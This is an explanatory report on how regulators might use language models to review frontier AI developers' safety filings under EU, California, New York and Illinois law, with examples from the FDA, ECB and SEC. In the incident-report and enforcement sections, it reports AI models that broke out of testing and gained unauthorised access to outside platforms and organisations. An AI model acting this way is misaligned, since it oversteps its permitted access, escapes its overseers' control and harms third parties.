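# Reviewing Frontier AI Developers' Safety Frameworks, Model Documentation and Incident Reports with Language Models

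## The filings, the laws behind them and the basic terms

A *frontier developer* is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Laws in the European Union and California require these companies to document how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to a public authority. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in 2027. Regulators must then read these filings. A *language model*, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, could do part of that reading by checking whether a document contains what the law requires, finding what changed since the last version, comparing a company's account with other evidence, or ranking incident reports by urgency.

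The filings come in three kinds. A *safety framework* is a developer's standing document on how it will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI tracks a few dangerous capabilities, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and must have specified safeguards in place for each level of capability.

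*Model documentation* describes one model, or several related models released together. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, has about 120 pages on tests, their results and the safeguards Anthropic chose. The category also includes model cards, the transparency reports that California requires, and two EU documents (the Model Documentation Form and the Model Report).

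An *incident report* is a developer's notice to a regulator of an event that the law requires it to report. The EU calls such an event a "serious incident" and the American states call it a "critical safety incident", though their definitions differ. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had gone rogue during security testing and hacked into a popular platform for programmers, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The platform was Hugging Face, and OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the AI Act, according to coverage linked from Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

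### Who must file what

All four regimes use the amount of computation in training, measured in elementary arithmetic operations (FLOP), as a rough proxy for danger. European Commission guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (EU Reporter, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply*, 2025). *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR, puts the threshold for the EU's safety duties at 10²⁵ FLOP, unless the Commission's AI Office grants a waiver. California's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, and its stricter duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

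The safety duties in the EU's AI Act are short and general, and a *Code of Practice* spells out how a developer can meet them. Signing is voluntary. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories; Meta declined to sign. A developer that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it complies, and the Commission warns in its guidelines that such a developer may face more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about its practices.

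California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first American statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new model, while only large developers must publish a safety framework. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which will release anonymised summaries of them from 2027, as Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes.

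New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to bring it closer to California's law. Older comparisons of the two laws are therefore unreliable on the RAISE Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, from October 2025, lists fines of $10 million and $30 million, which come from the earlier version. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation.

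Illinois was the third state to enact such a law, after California and New York. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), though *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) gives the date as 7 July. Unlike the California and New York laws, it requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. Its duties take effect in two stages, which *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) sets out separately. *IL SB0315* (LegiScan, 2026) summarises what developers must file, and *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (Illinois Senate Republicans, 2026) gives the clearest account of who receives the filings and the deadline for reporting incidents.

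| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 |
| **Who** | Developers of general-purpose models; safety duties from 10²⁵ FLOP | Frontier developers from 10²⁶ FLOP; stricter duties above $500 million revenue | Large frontier developers, above $500 million revenue | Frontier developers; most duties fall on large ones |
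| **Safety framework** | Goes to the AI Office | Public, on the developer's website; yearly update | Public; more detail than in California | Public; yearly update |
| **Model documentation** | Model Report to the AI Office around release; Documentation Form on request | Public transparency report before deployment | Close to California's | Public transparency report before deployment |
| **Risk summaries on internal use** | Part of the Model Report, where relevant | To OES every three months, or on another agreed schedule | Close to California's | To the state emergency agency (IEMA-OHS), regularly |
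| **Incident reports** | To the AI Office within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | To OES within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | To the state within 72 hours | To IEMA-OHS and the Attorney General within 72 hours |
| **What the public sees** | Summary of training data; summaries of safety documents where risk management needs them | Frameworks and transparency reports, with redactions; anonymised incident summaries from 2027 | Frameworks | Frameworks, transparency reports, audit results in some form |
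| **Maximum penalty** | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | Civil penalties, with a separate ceiling for repeat violations |
| **Main sources** | Kodama and Chen; EU Reporter | Kodama and Chen; Future of Privacy Forum | Kodama and Chen; The Paypers | LegiScan; Davis Wright Tremaine; Latham & Watkins |

The EU's penalty figure, from Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), is much larger than the American ones. For a developer with $10 billion in yearly turnover, 3% is $300 million. California's $1 million fine applies to each violation, so the total can be higher, but only large developers face it. A smaller company that crosses the 10²⁶ threshold must still produce a transparency report and incident reports, but it isn't subject to that fine.

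Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. Each *commitment* in the framework, meaning a statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, therefore carries legal weight, and the difference between "we will" and "we may" matters legally. The statute lists topics that a framework must cover, each of which is a *required element*, but it leaves the developer to decide which practices to promise.

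Under the Code, the deadline for first reporting an incident depends on the harm. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model), ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The developer must then file an intermediate report at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. An incident that stays open for half a year would produce about eight reports.

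The state laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a de facto national standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison that runs to June 2026, finds that the EU rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any state law. For example, the Code lists harmful manipulation of people as a risk and SB 53 does not, so a checklist written for California will miss some of what the EU covers.

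### Where enforcement stands in December 2026

The AI Office could talk to developers from August 2025 but could not compel them. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough.

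The first formal requests for information went out in the last full week of August. The only source for the exact day is *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, which gives Monday 24 August. Its author, Mätzler, is well placed to know because his firm represents developers. On Wednesday 26 August, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The same day, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies had received requests. The Commission's statement of 1 September, as reported by AFP in The Star, confirms that number but does not say when the requests were sent.

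According to Euractiv, the 30 or so companies received questions about copyright, but only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety, because the Commission was already in close contact with several others. The number of companies that had to explain their safety practices is not public. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to learn how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor use after release. A company that doesn't answer a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

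Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. By mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was reporting that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The same newsletter summarises an open letter in which civil society groups and members of the European Parliament call for the EU to verify developers' claims itself, because the most demanding duties rest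 on self-declaration.

California's first year is harder for outsiders to assess, partly because OES has not yet published its first incident summaries. The fullest treatment so far is *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues. They interpret SB 53 as a way to produce evidence. Legislating early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave the public exposed, so the law lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the means to check that evidence.

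Whether the checking happens depends on decisions the statute leaves open. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues name three: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how to triage information about incidents. They also think California needs a stronger corps of evaluators and must ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The group has unusually close ties to both the state and the developers. One of its writers now works at OES, another at Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group at OpenAI.

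### Why a regulator might want a machine to read

So few companies publish safety frameworks that one official could read them all in a few weeks. The burden comes from long documents, repeated filings and deadlines. A system card can run past a hundred pages. Each large developer in California must produce four risk summaries a year by default, plus a transparency report for each new model. From January 2027, one serious event may require reports to authorities in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, with different deadlines and definitions, and each authority will want to know whether the account it received matches the others.

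Staff are few by comparison. The Commission said in 2025 that the whole AI Office had a little over 125 people, many of whom work on research funding, innovation or other parts of the Act. In California and Illinois, the reports go to emergency agencies that mainly handle fires, floods and earthquakes. Neither agency can assume that someone with a machine learning background will be on duty when a 24-hour notice arrives.

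Language models are therefore most attractive for reading that is dull, recurrent and urgent, and least attractive where a filing calls for judgement about whether a safeguard would work. To separate these cases, it helps to sort questions about a filing into four levels: whether an item is present, specific, consistent with other evidence, and true. *Document-only review*, which uses what developers have written and has no access to their models, staff or internal records, becomes less reliable with each level.

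### Terms for judging a machine reader

Two terms describe how the software works and how it goes wrong.

*Retrieval* means first finding relevant passages and then giving them to the model to answer from. If a user asks whether a long system card mentions outside testers, the software might select the ten passages that look most relevant and give the model only those. If the only mention is in a passage it left out, the model will wrongly answer that the card doesn't mention any.

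A *hallucination* is a statement by a language model that is false or that its cited source does not support. For example, a model might write that a developer promises yearly outside audits in its framework, but cite a page that covers only internal reviews.

The other terms measure performance. *Recall* is the share of real problems that a reviewer flags, and *precision* is the share of flags that point to real problems. Suppose a set of filings lacks 20 required elements, and a model raises 25 flags, 15 of them correct. Its recall is 15/20, or 75%, and its precision is 15/25, or 60%. Raising one usually lowers the other. A model told to flag anything doubtful will miss fewer problems but raise more false flags. For a regulator, a missed problem is worse than a false flag, because an official can dismiss a false flag in minutes, but nobody will look for a gap that the model missed.

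All of this presupposes that people agree on what counts as a problem. An *agreement coefficient* measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The most common one, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and pₑ the share on which they would agree if each answered at random, at their own usual rates. Say two lawyers check 100 elements. Both call 85 present and 5 missing, and they split on the other 10, five each way. They agree 90% of the time, which sounds excellent. But each of them says "present" in 90 cases out of 100, so chance alone would bring them together on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the elements, and kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to more than two raters and copes with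 gaps in the ratings. The correction matters for safety filings in particular: most required elements are usually there, so a program that answered "present" every time would agree with the lawyers nine times in ten and find nothing.

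## What regulators already do with generative AI

Regulators of medicines, banks and securities markets already give their staff language models for reading what companies submit. Staff mostly use them to search and summarize. When these agencies use AI to look for rule-breaking, it mainly helps them choose what a person should examine, and a person decides whether a rule was broken. The agencies have published far more about what their tools can do than about how often the tools are wrong.

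### Elsa at the US Food and Drug Administration

The best-documented example is Elsa, a chatbot for staff at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews drugs and medical devices before companies can sell them. The agency announced it on 2 June 2025, almost a month ahead of schedule (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*). According to the FDA, staff were already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical protocols (plans for trials on patients), shorten scientific evaluations and pick high-priority inspection targets. It could also summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write code for databases.

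Elsa ran in a high-security government cloud, and its models did not train on data from companies the FDA regulates. RAPS's *FDA* (2025) reports that Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's chief AI officer, described other safeguards, aimed at errors, at an industry meeting later that month. Staff received training and pop-up reminders to verify Elsa's output, and the system had to cite its sources when staff used it to work on documents.

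Walsh first said that Elsa therefore couldn't hallucinate. He later limited this claim to users who work from a document library with forced citations, and accepted that without a library Elsa could hallucinate like any other language model. Even the narrower claim is too strong, because although a forced citation lets a reader quickly check that a source exists, the model can still misreport its contents. For example, it might cite the right page of a trial report but give the wrong number of dropouts.

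In July 2025 CNN published accounts from current and former FDA staff about Elsa, the agency's generative AI tool. Three employees said that Elsa had made up studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). One source said that anything they had no time to double-check was unreliable. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, replied that he had not heard those concerns and that staff used Elsa voluntarily. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told Engadget that CNN had taken information out of context and relied on "disgruntled former employees" and on people who had never used the current version.

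About a week later, NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* reported two more failures. An FDA reviewer had stopped using Elsa to draft letters to drug companies because it invented FDA guidance documents. One was so believable that colleagues searched the agency's network for it. Another employee asked Elsa for a link to a passage of statute that they knew existed and got a broken one. This time, a department spokesperson wrote that language models "inherently hallucinate" and that the FDA had therefore added guardrails, disclaimers and training. This is hard to reconcile with Walsh's first statement a month earlier.

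These accounts come from a handful of mostly anonymous people, while Walsh said Elsa had around 6,000 weekly users. They are good evidence that Elsa made such errors, but they don't show how often. The invented guidance is still the most useful case for an AI regulator, because the error concerned the agency's own rules. A letter accusing a developer of ignoring a nonexistent provision would embarrass the regulator and help the developer in any dispute.

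RAPS reported that some staff also noticed that Elsa's training data ended in April 2024. A model with that cutoff would have no information about California's SB 53, which became law more than a year later, unless someone gave it the text.

Elsa's first version also lacked most of the material reviewers needed. The reviewer who spoke to NOTUS said the tool could not access agency files because of patient privacy concerns, and that the FDA did not want engineers from Anthropic, whose Claude model powered Elsa, to see those files. Staff had to gather documents and feed them in by hand.

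The FDA released Elsa 4.0, a new version of its generative AI tool, on 6 May 2026. The agency had merged more than 40 separate sources of applications and submissions into one platform, HALO, and said it had begun connecting Elsa to HALO so that staff could query the data without uploading documents each time. Elsa 4.0 can also turn scanned documents into searchable text, draw charts, draft documents and run custom agents that carry out multi-step tasks. It has a web search feature, although the FDA says Elsa is still not connected to the internet. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) reports that the agency had replaced Claude with Google's Gemini by the time of the release.

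The main safeguard in 2026 is human checking. The FDA says its experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and uses of the output. That is demanding for a tool that draws on 40 sources at once, and Athni gives three reasons why the agency may fall short. First, an error in retrieval can now spread through a whole review instead of staying in one chat. Second, the department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and rehired only some of them, so there may be too few people to check. Third, reviewers who read fewer original documents may become less able to notice mistakes. All three are predictions rather than observed failures, but an AI regulator with a small staff would face the same risks from the start.

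Elsa's future now depends on new leaders. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer had all left by late July. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said that AI remained a top priority, while Tala Fakhouri, a specialist in AI and regulatory strategy, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who was leading the agency-wide work. The FDA has also appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI (RAPS, *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*).

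### The European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's largest banks. It began its digital programme in 2020, according to Grant Thornton's *Responsible AI in Banking*, and in 2023 it asked supervisors how generative AI might help them. They suggested more than 40 uses, and the ECB built several prototypes. One answered questions about supervisory methods and cited the internal documents behind each answer. Another turned plain-language questions into code that finds figures in a database.

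Athena is the tool that most resembles what an AI regulator would need. An ECB speaker called it "ChatGPT for supervision" in a 2024 speech republished by the Bank for International Settlements. According to the ECB, by October 2025 it was helping supervisors search millions of pages and summarise key points. The ECB also planned to let supervisors query Agora, its central store of supervisory data, in plain English. Athena runs in its own secure environment, and supervisors take all final decisions. The 2024 speech's description of Athena's results as "robust" is not a measurement.

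The ECB also has more specialised tools. The consultancy iason lists Delphi, which looks for early signs of risk in market data and social media; Heimdall, which supports checks on whether people are fit to run a bank; Navi, which maps complex ownership structures; and Medusa, which manages supervisory findings. Medusa seems closest to a compliance checker, but it is described as managing findings, not making them. It is unclear how far any of the four relies on a language model.

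The ECB and the Bank of England co-chair a working group of central banks that is exploring language models. The ECB also exchanges knowledge on supervisory technology with the Monetary Authority of Singapore.

### The Securities and Exchange Commission

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does the work most similar to an AI regulator's, because much of its job is reading what companies disclose. It set up an AI task force in August 2025. The SEC's chair said in March 2026 that the task force's remit includes tools to review disclosures faster, assess which firms to examine, detect possible fraud and rule violations, respond to public comments on proposed rules, and evaluate risks to the whole market (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*). He did not say which of these tools were already in use.

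Szczepanik (2025) described safeguards in more detail six months earlier, in the SEC's own *OMB Memorandum M-25-21 Compliance Plan*. She wrote that staff had access to several language models through secure internal systems and that the agency vets, licenses and evaluates the models on an ongoing basis, but she gave no results from the evaluations. She was still drafting an agency-wide framework for managing AI risks, and the SEC did not yet have a process for confirming that divisions follow the minimum safeguards. The SEC may not have access to the code or weights of commercial products, in which case it has to judge them by their output.

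Federal policy also requires the SEC to list its uses of AI. Szczepanik planned to have each division certify every year that its list is complete, though divisions can ask to withhold sensitive uses from the public version. The SEC (2024) web page, last reviewed in October 2026, links to the 2025 inventory and now refers to "super intelligence", or SI. An executive order directed federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence" (FDA, 2026), so a search for recent documents should include both terms.

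### Summaries are common, findings of non-compliance are rare

The table sorts what the three agencies describe by how close each task comes to a legal finding.

| Task | FDA | ECB | SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search and summary** | Side-effect reports; search across HALO | Athena, across millions of pages | Faster review of disclosures |
| **Choosing what people examine** | Sites for inspection | Delphi, for early signs of risk | Firms to examine; possible fraud and rule violations |
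| **Deciding that a firm broke a rule** | People | People | People |

Atkins gives the fullest reasons for the last row. He argues that an algorithm may detect an anomaly but does not weigh credibility or assess intent, and that due process requires human involvement at every stage of the SEC's risk assessments. He therefore rules out enforcement actions based solely on algorithmic detection.

His argument is strong for fraud, where intent matters, but weaker for a missing item in a safety framework. An official can confirm that a framework omits a topic listed in SB 53 by reading the document, without assessing the developer's intent. The SEC's task is also harder because companies must disclose what a reasonable shareholder would probably consider important. Atkins prefers that test to checklists, but a model needs judgement to apply it. The AI laws rely more on lists, so a model may be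 more useful for a first check under those laws than the SEC's caution suggests.

In one small precedent, reported by Al-Faruque, an FDA reviewer used Elsa, the agency's generative AI tool, to check test reports against ISO standards, which set out technical requirements much as the EU's Code of Practice does. But this was one person's use in the tool's first days. Some of the staff Al-Faruque interviewed found Elsa accurate, while others said it could give wrong answers.

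The choice of what to examine, in the middle row of the table, deserves more attention than it usually gets because it can matter as much as a finding. Sidley's *FDA's Elsa at Eleven Months* reports that the FDA has been piloting one-day inspections since April 2026 and that AI helps pick low-risk facilities for them. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026), FDA officials have also named the choice of inspection sites as an example of how they use AI. A person still signs every finding, but the software influences which findings are possible. Inspectors who visit a site wrongly rated as high-risk will find nothing, but they spend less time at a site wrongly rated as low-risk and may never discover the mistake.

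### Claims of time saved are not measurements of accuracy

Al-Faruque reports a claim that Elsa cut a task from two or three days to six minutes. The health department told NOTUS that Elsa had "markedly improved efficiencies", but gave no figure. Studies from Sentinel, the FDA's system for tracking the safety of products already on the market, took at least three to four weeks, and Walsh thought AI could potentially produce them in real time.

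None of this shows whether the output was right. Time savings also mean little unless they include the time people spend checking. One FDA employee told CNN, as quoted by Futurism, that they wasted a lot of extra time on Elsa because of the "heightened vigilance" it required. If a tool produces a summary in six minutes but a reviewer needs two days to verify it against the originals, the agency has saved almost nothing. Skipping the verification does save time, but the agency is then relying on a summary of unknown quality.

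Counts of use have the same weakness. The number of weekly users shows an agency only that staff find a tool convenient. Bilodeau cites a Bipartisan Policy Center study that found the number of AI uses the FDA reported rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025, but a longer list could include both good and bad uses.

The FDA gave no error rate when it announced Elsa's launch or version 4.0, and neither Atkins nor Szczepanik gave one for the SEC's tools. An AI regulator can therefore learn from these agencies' examples what to try and which safeguards to adopt, but not what recall or precision to expect.

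### Whether AI regulators use these tools themselves

It is not clear whether the EU AI Office, California's Office of Emergency Services or the new office in New York uses language models to read filings, or plans to. The federal policy behind the SEC's inventory does not bind state agencies or the EU, so it does not require them to disclose such use. In 2025 the ECB became an observer in a group on AI in financial services under the AI Board, which the AI Act created. The group deals with cooperation between financial supervisors and the authorities that apply the Act, but it also puts ECB staff who know Athena in touch with AI Office staff who will have to read safety frameworks.

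An AI regulator that adopted a tool like Elsa would also face a conflict of interest that the FDA does not. Elsa ran first on Anthropic's model and then on Google's, and neither company submits drugs to the FDA for approval. But both must send their safety documents to the AI Office. If the Office bought its reading tool from either company, it would be using that company's model to assess the company's own filings, and giving that model the confidential filings of competitors.

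## Keeping confidential filings confidential

Much of what developers write for regulators is already public. In California, developers publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports on their websites, so an official can put them into any model without disclosing confidential information. Before putting in a filing that only the regulator holds, the agency has to decide which parts are sensitive, which companies would handle the text, how long each would keep a copy, and which other developers' filings the same system can access.

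### What unpublished filings contain

The EU's AI Office receives the most sensitive documents. Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), signatories give it their unredacted safety frameworks, and their Model Reports redacted only where national security law requires it. California and New York let developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years, but they do not have to file it.

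Unpublished filings can contain five kinds of sensitive material:

- A Model Report describes the attackers a developer is preparing for and all the security measures it has in place. Someone who wanted to steal the model's weights would learn where the defences stop.
- It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the test concerned biological weapons, some samples might be usable instructions. The section on safeguards covers their limitations, which would help anyone trying to get around them.
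- Trade secrets appear in the account of how the developer trained the model and in a high-level plan for the next six months of development. A competitor could copy a technique or time a release to spoil A's.
- The final report on an incident traces its root cause, including the inputs involved and the safeguards that failed. Until the developer fixes the flaw, this is a recipe for repeating the incident. The report may also identify victims.
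- In California, employees can report dangers to the authorities. Removing the employee's name may not be enough, because the date of a meeting or the name of an internal test can tell an employer who wrote the report. The employee could then lose their job.

### What the law requires

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else "involved in the application" of the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and security interests. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it as soon as they no longer need it. The Code confirms that this protection covers filings sent to the AI Office under the Code.

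A company that processes filings for the AI Office is probably "involved in the application" of the Act, so Article 78 would bind it directly. The Office should still write the duty into its contract, so that its remedy does not depend on how a court interprets those words. The duty to delete data is harder to meet with commercial services. If a vendor keeps prompts for 30 days, it may hold a copy for weeks after the official has stopped needing it. The Office can delete its own copy early, since signatories must keep their records of incidents for at least five years.

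*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is the closest thing to an explicit rule on outside help. It covers independent experts who evaluate models for the European Commission. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the past 12 months. It must also assess their information security, and experts must commit to confidentiality under Article 78. The rules don't cover software that reads documents, but a vendor that receives the same secrets poses much the same risk, so the rules are a sensible minimum for vendors too.

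*California SB 53* (2025) requires the Office of Emergency Services to take "all necessary precautions" to restrict reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. It also exempts those reports, incident reports and employees' reports from the state's public-records law. Officials may pass incident and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The statute doesn't list private vendors as recipients. It also doesn't specify whether running a report through a vendor's model counts as passing it on, but the cautious reading is that it does if any of the vendor's employees could read the text. The public-records exemption prevents a journalist or competitor from getting the report through a request to the state, but it doesn't stop a litigant from demanding a copy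 from the vendor.

New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), is slightly looser. It requires "all reasonable precautions" and restricts reports on internal use to "authorized" personnel, which leaves more room to authorise a contractor. The state may share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies. When it does, it may consider trade-secret risks, whereas California must consider them. Both kinds of document are exempt from public-records requests. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the new office can also make rules that require further reporting, including after an incident, so the volume of confidential text may grow.

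Trade-secret law generally protects information only while it stays secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. If a training method leaks through a regulator's vendor and becomes widely known, the developer can permanently lose that protection, even if the vendor pays damages. Maienza, writing for the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that an AI system's competitive edge often lies in how its developer trained it, and that developers therefore increasingly rely on trade secrets.

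A developer could also resist automated review by claiming trade secrecy with little evidence. A post on Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies because it lets them make such claims while regulators must show strict necessity. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to limit this tactic in proceedings that could lead to a fine. It can require a developer to justify each confidentiality claim and supply a non-confidential version, and it may treat whatever the developer fails to justify as not confidential. Non-confidential versions would also help in routine reviews, because officials could run them through a less protected model.

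### How a commercial model could expose a filing

| Path | How the text gets out | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| **Retention** | The vendor stores prompts and answers | Zero-retention contract, or storage that the regulator controls |
| **Training** | A later model reproduces passages | Contractual ban on training |
| **Human review** | Vendor staff read text that a filter has flagged | Reviewers chosen by the regulator; a log of every access |
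| **Subcontractors** | A cloud host or search tool receives the text | Approved list of subcontractors; no web search |
| **Legal demands** | A court or foreign authority orders the vendor to hand over its copy | No stored copy; a duty to notify the regulator |
| **Breach** | An intruder or employee steals stored text | Short storage; encryption with the regulator's own keys |
| **Carry-over between cases** | An answer about one developer draws on another's filing | Separate document stores and sessions; no training on filings |

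Retention terms deserve the closest reading, because a stored copy can be reviewed by people, demanded in legal proceedings or stolen. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Customers need OpenAI's approval to exclude their content from these logs. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models (Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors) for at least 30 days on every platform. Anthropic says it does this because some misuse only becomes visible across many requests.

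Large customers objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement. It led Microsoft, which develops its own models, to restrict internal use of Anthropic's, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have since proposed alternatives. OpenAI is testing a system that would send it a narrow safety signal instead of the customer's content, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic is phasing in a system that keeps the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud storage, and in the meantime it offers some customers temporary zero retention for its Fable models. Anthropic still retains data for 30 days by default, so Willing's headline overstates the change.

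Zero retention also doesn't cover every feature. Under the terms in Anthropic's *API and data retention*, documents uploaded through its file service are kept until the customer deletes them or they expire, batch jobs are kept for 29 days, and data from its code-execution tool can be kept for up to 30. The software doesn't block these features for zero-retention customers, so an official who uploads a Model Report through the file service, instead of including it in the prompt, loses zero-retention protection without seeing an error message. The regulator should block such features itself.

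Anthropic may also keep content for up to two years, even under zero retention, if its safety systems flag it. This exception matters more to an AI regulator than to almost any other customer, because an automated filter could mistake a Model Report with sample answers from a biological weapons test for a request for help with biological weapons. The vendor may therefore be most likely to keep the pages that would do the most harm if they leaked. Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers read retained text, and records each access in a log they cannot alter, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The log would help after a leak but wouldn't prevent one. A regulator should negotiate an exemption from flagging, or remove the sample answers before using the model.

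Training is easier to control by contract. Anthropic, for example, promises not to train on retained data without the customer's express permission.

Buying access to a model through a cloud company changes who holds the text a regulator submits. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting under which Amazon's cloud business neither stores requests durably nor shares them with the model's maker. This setting isn't available for every model. At launch, AWS offered Fable 5 only under a setting called "provider_data_share", but Anthropic now states that retained data stays within Amazon's cloud. A regulator should get written confirmation of the data terms for the exact model it plans to use.

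FedRAMP, the US federal programme for authorising cloud services, assesses how well a service protects data against intruders and careless staff. Authorisation is useful evidence about the risk of breaches, but it doesn't show whether the vendor may keep prompts or competes with the company that wrote the filing. It applies to a particular service, not to everything the vendor sells. The programme serves federal agencies, so California, New York and the EU must decide for themselves what standard to require.

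Confidential details from one developer's filings can leak into the review of another's. Vendor contracts cannot prevent this, because it happens inside the regulator's own system. For example, an official might ask whether a two-day plan for responding to stolen weights is unusually slow. If the software searches every filing at once, it may answer with a rival's unpublished plan, and the official may repeat that detail in a meeting. The safest default is to let the software search only the files of the developer under review. Comparisons across developers should run separately, and their results should stay inside the agency.

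### Reading one developer's report with a competitor's model

Suppose the AI Office wants to analyse developer A's unpublished Model Report, and the best model for the job comes from A's competitor, B. The report covers A's security measures, samples from its biological tests and its plans for the next six months.

The Commission already has strict rules for a similar situation. If B faced a fine and wanted to see A's unredacted documents to defend itself, the Commission would normally show them only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who could not be B's employees or pass the contents on to B. These limits apply even when B's right to defend itself is at stake, so it would be odd to send A's secrets to B's servers because B's model is good at reviewing documents.

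With its standard interface, B could hold A's whole report for 30 days, and its staff could read any pages that its filters flagged. A promise not to train on the text would help little, since an employee who had read A's plans could still act on them. This option is hard to reconcile with Article 78.

Under a zero-retention contract, B would not routinely keep a copy of the report. But B's computers would still process it in readable form, and the exceptions for flagged content and certain features would still apply. Anthropic also keeps its safety classifiers' results under such contracts. The Office could not easily check that B had deleted the rest. It would also need B's approval for the arrangement, and Anthropic reserves the right to change or withdraw its temporary offer, so the Office would depend on the goodwill of a company it supervises.

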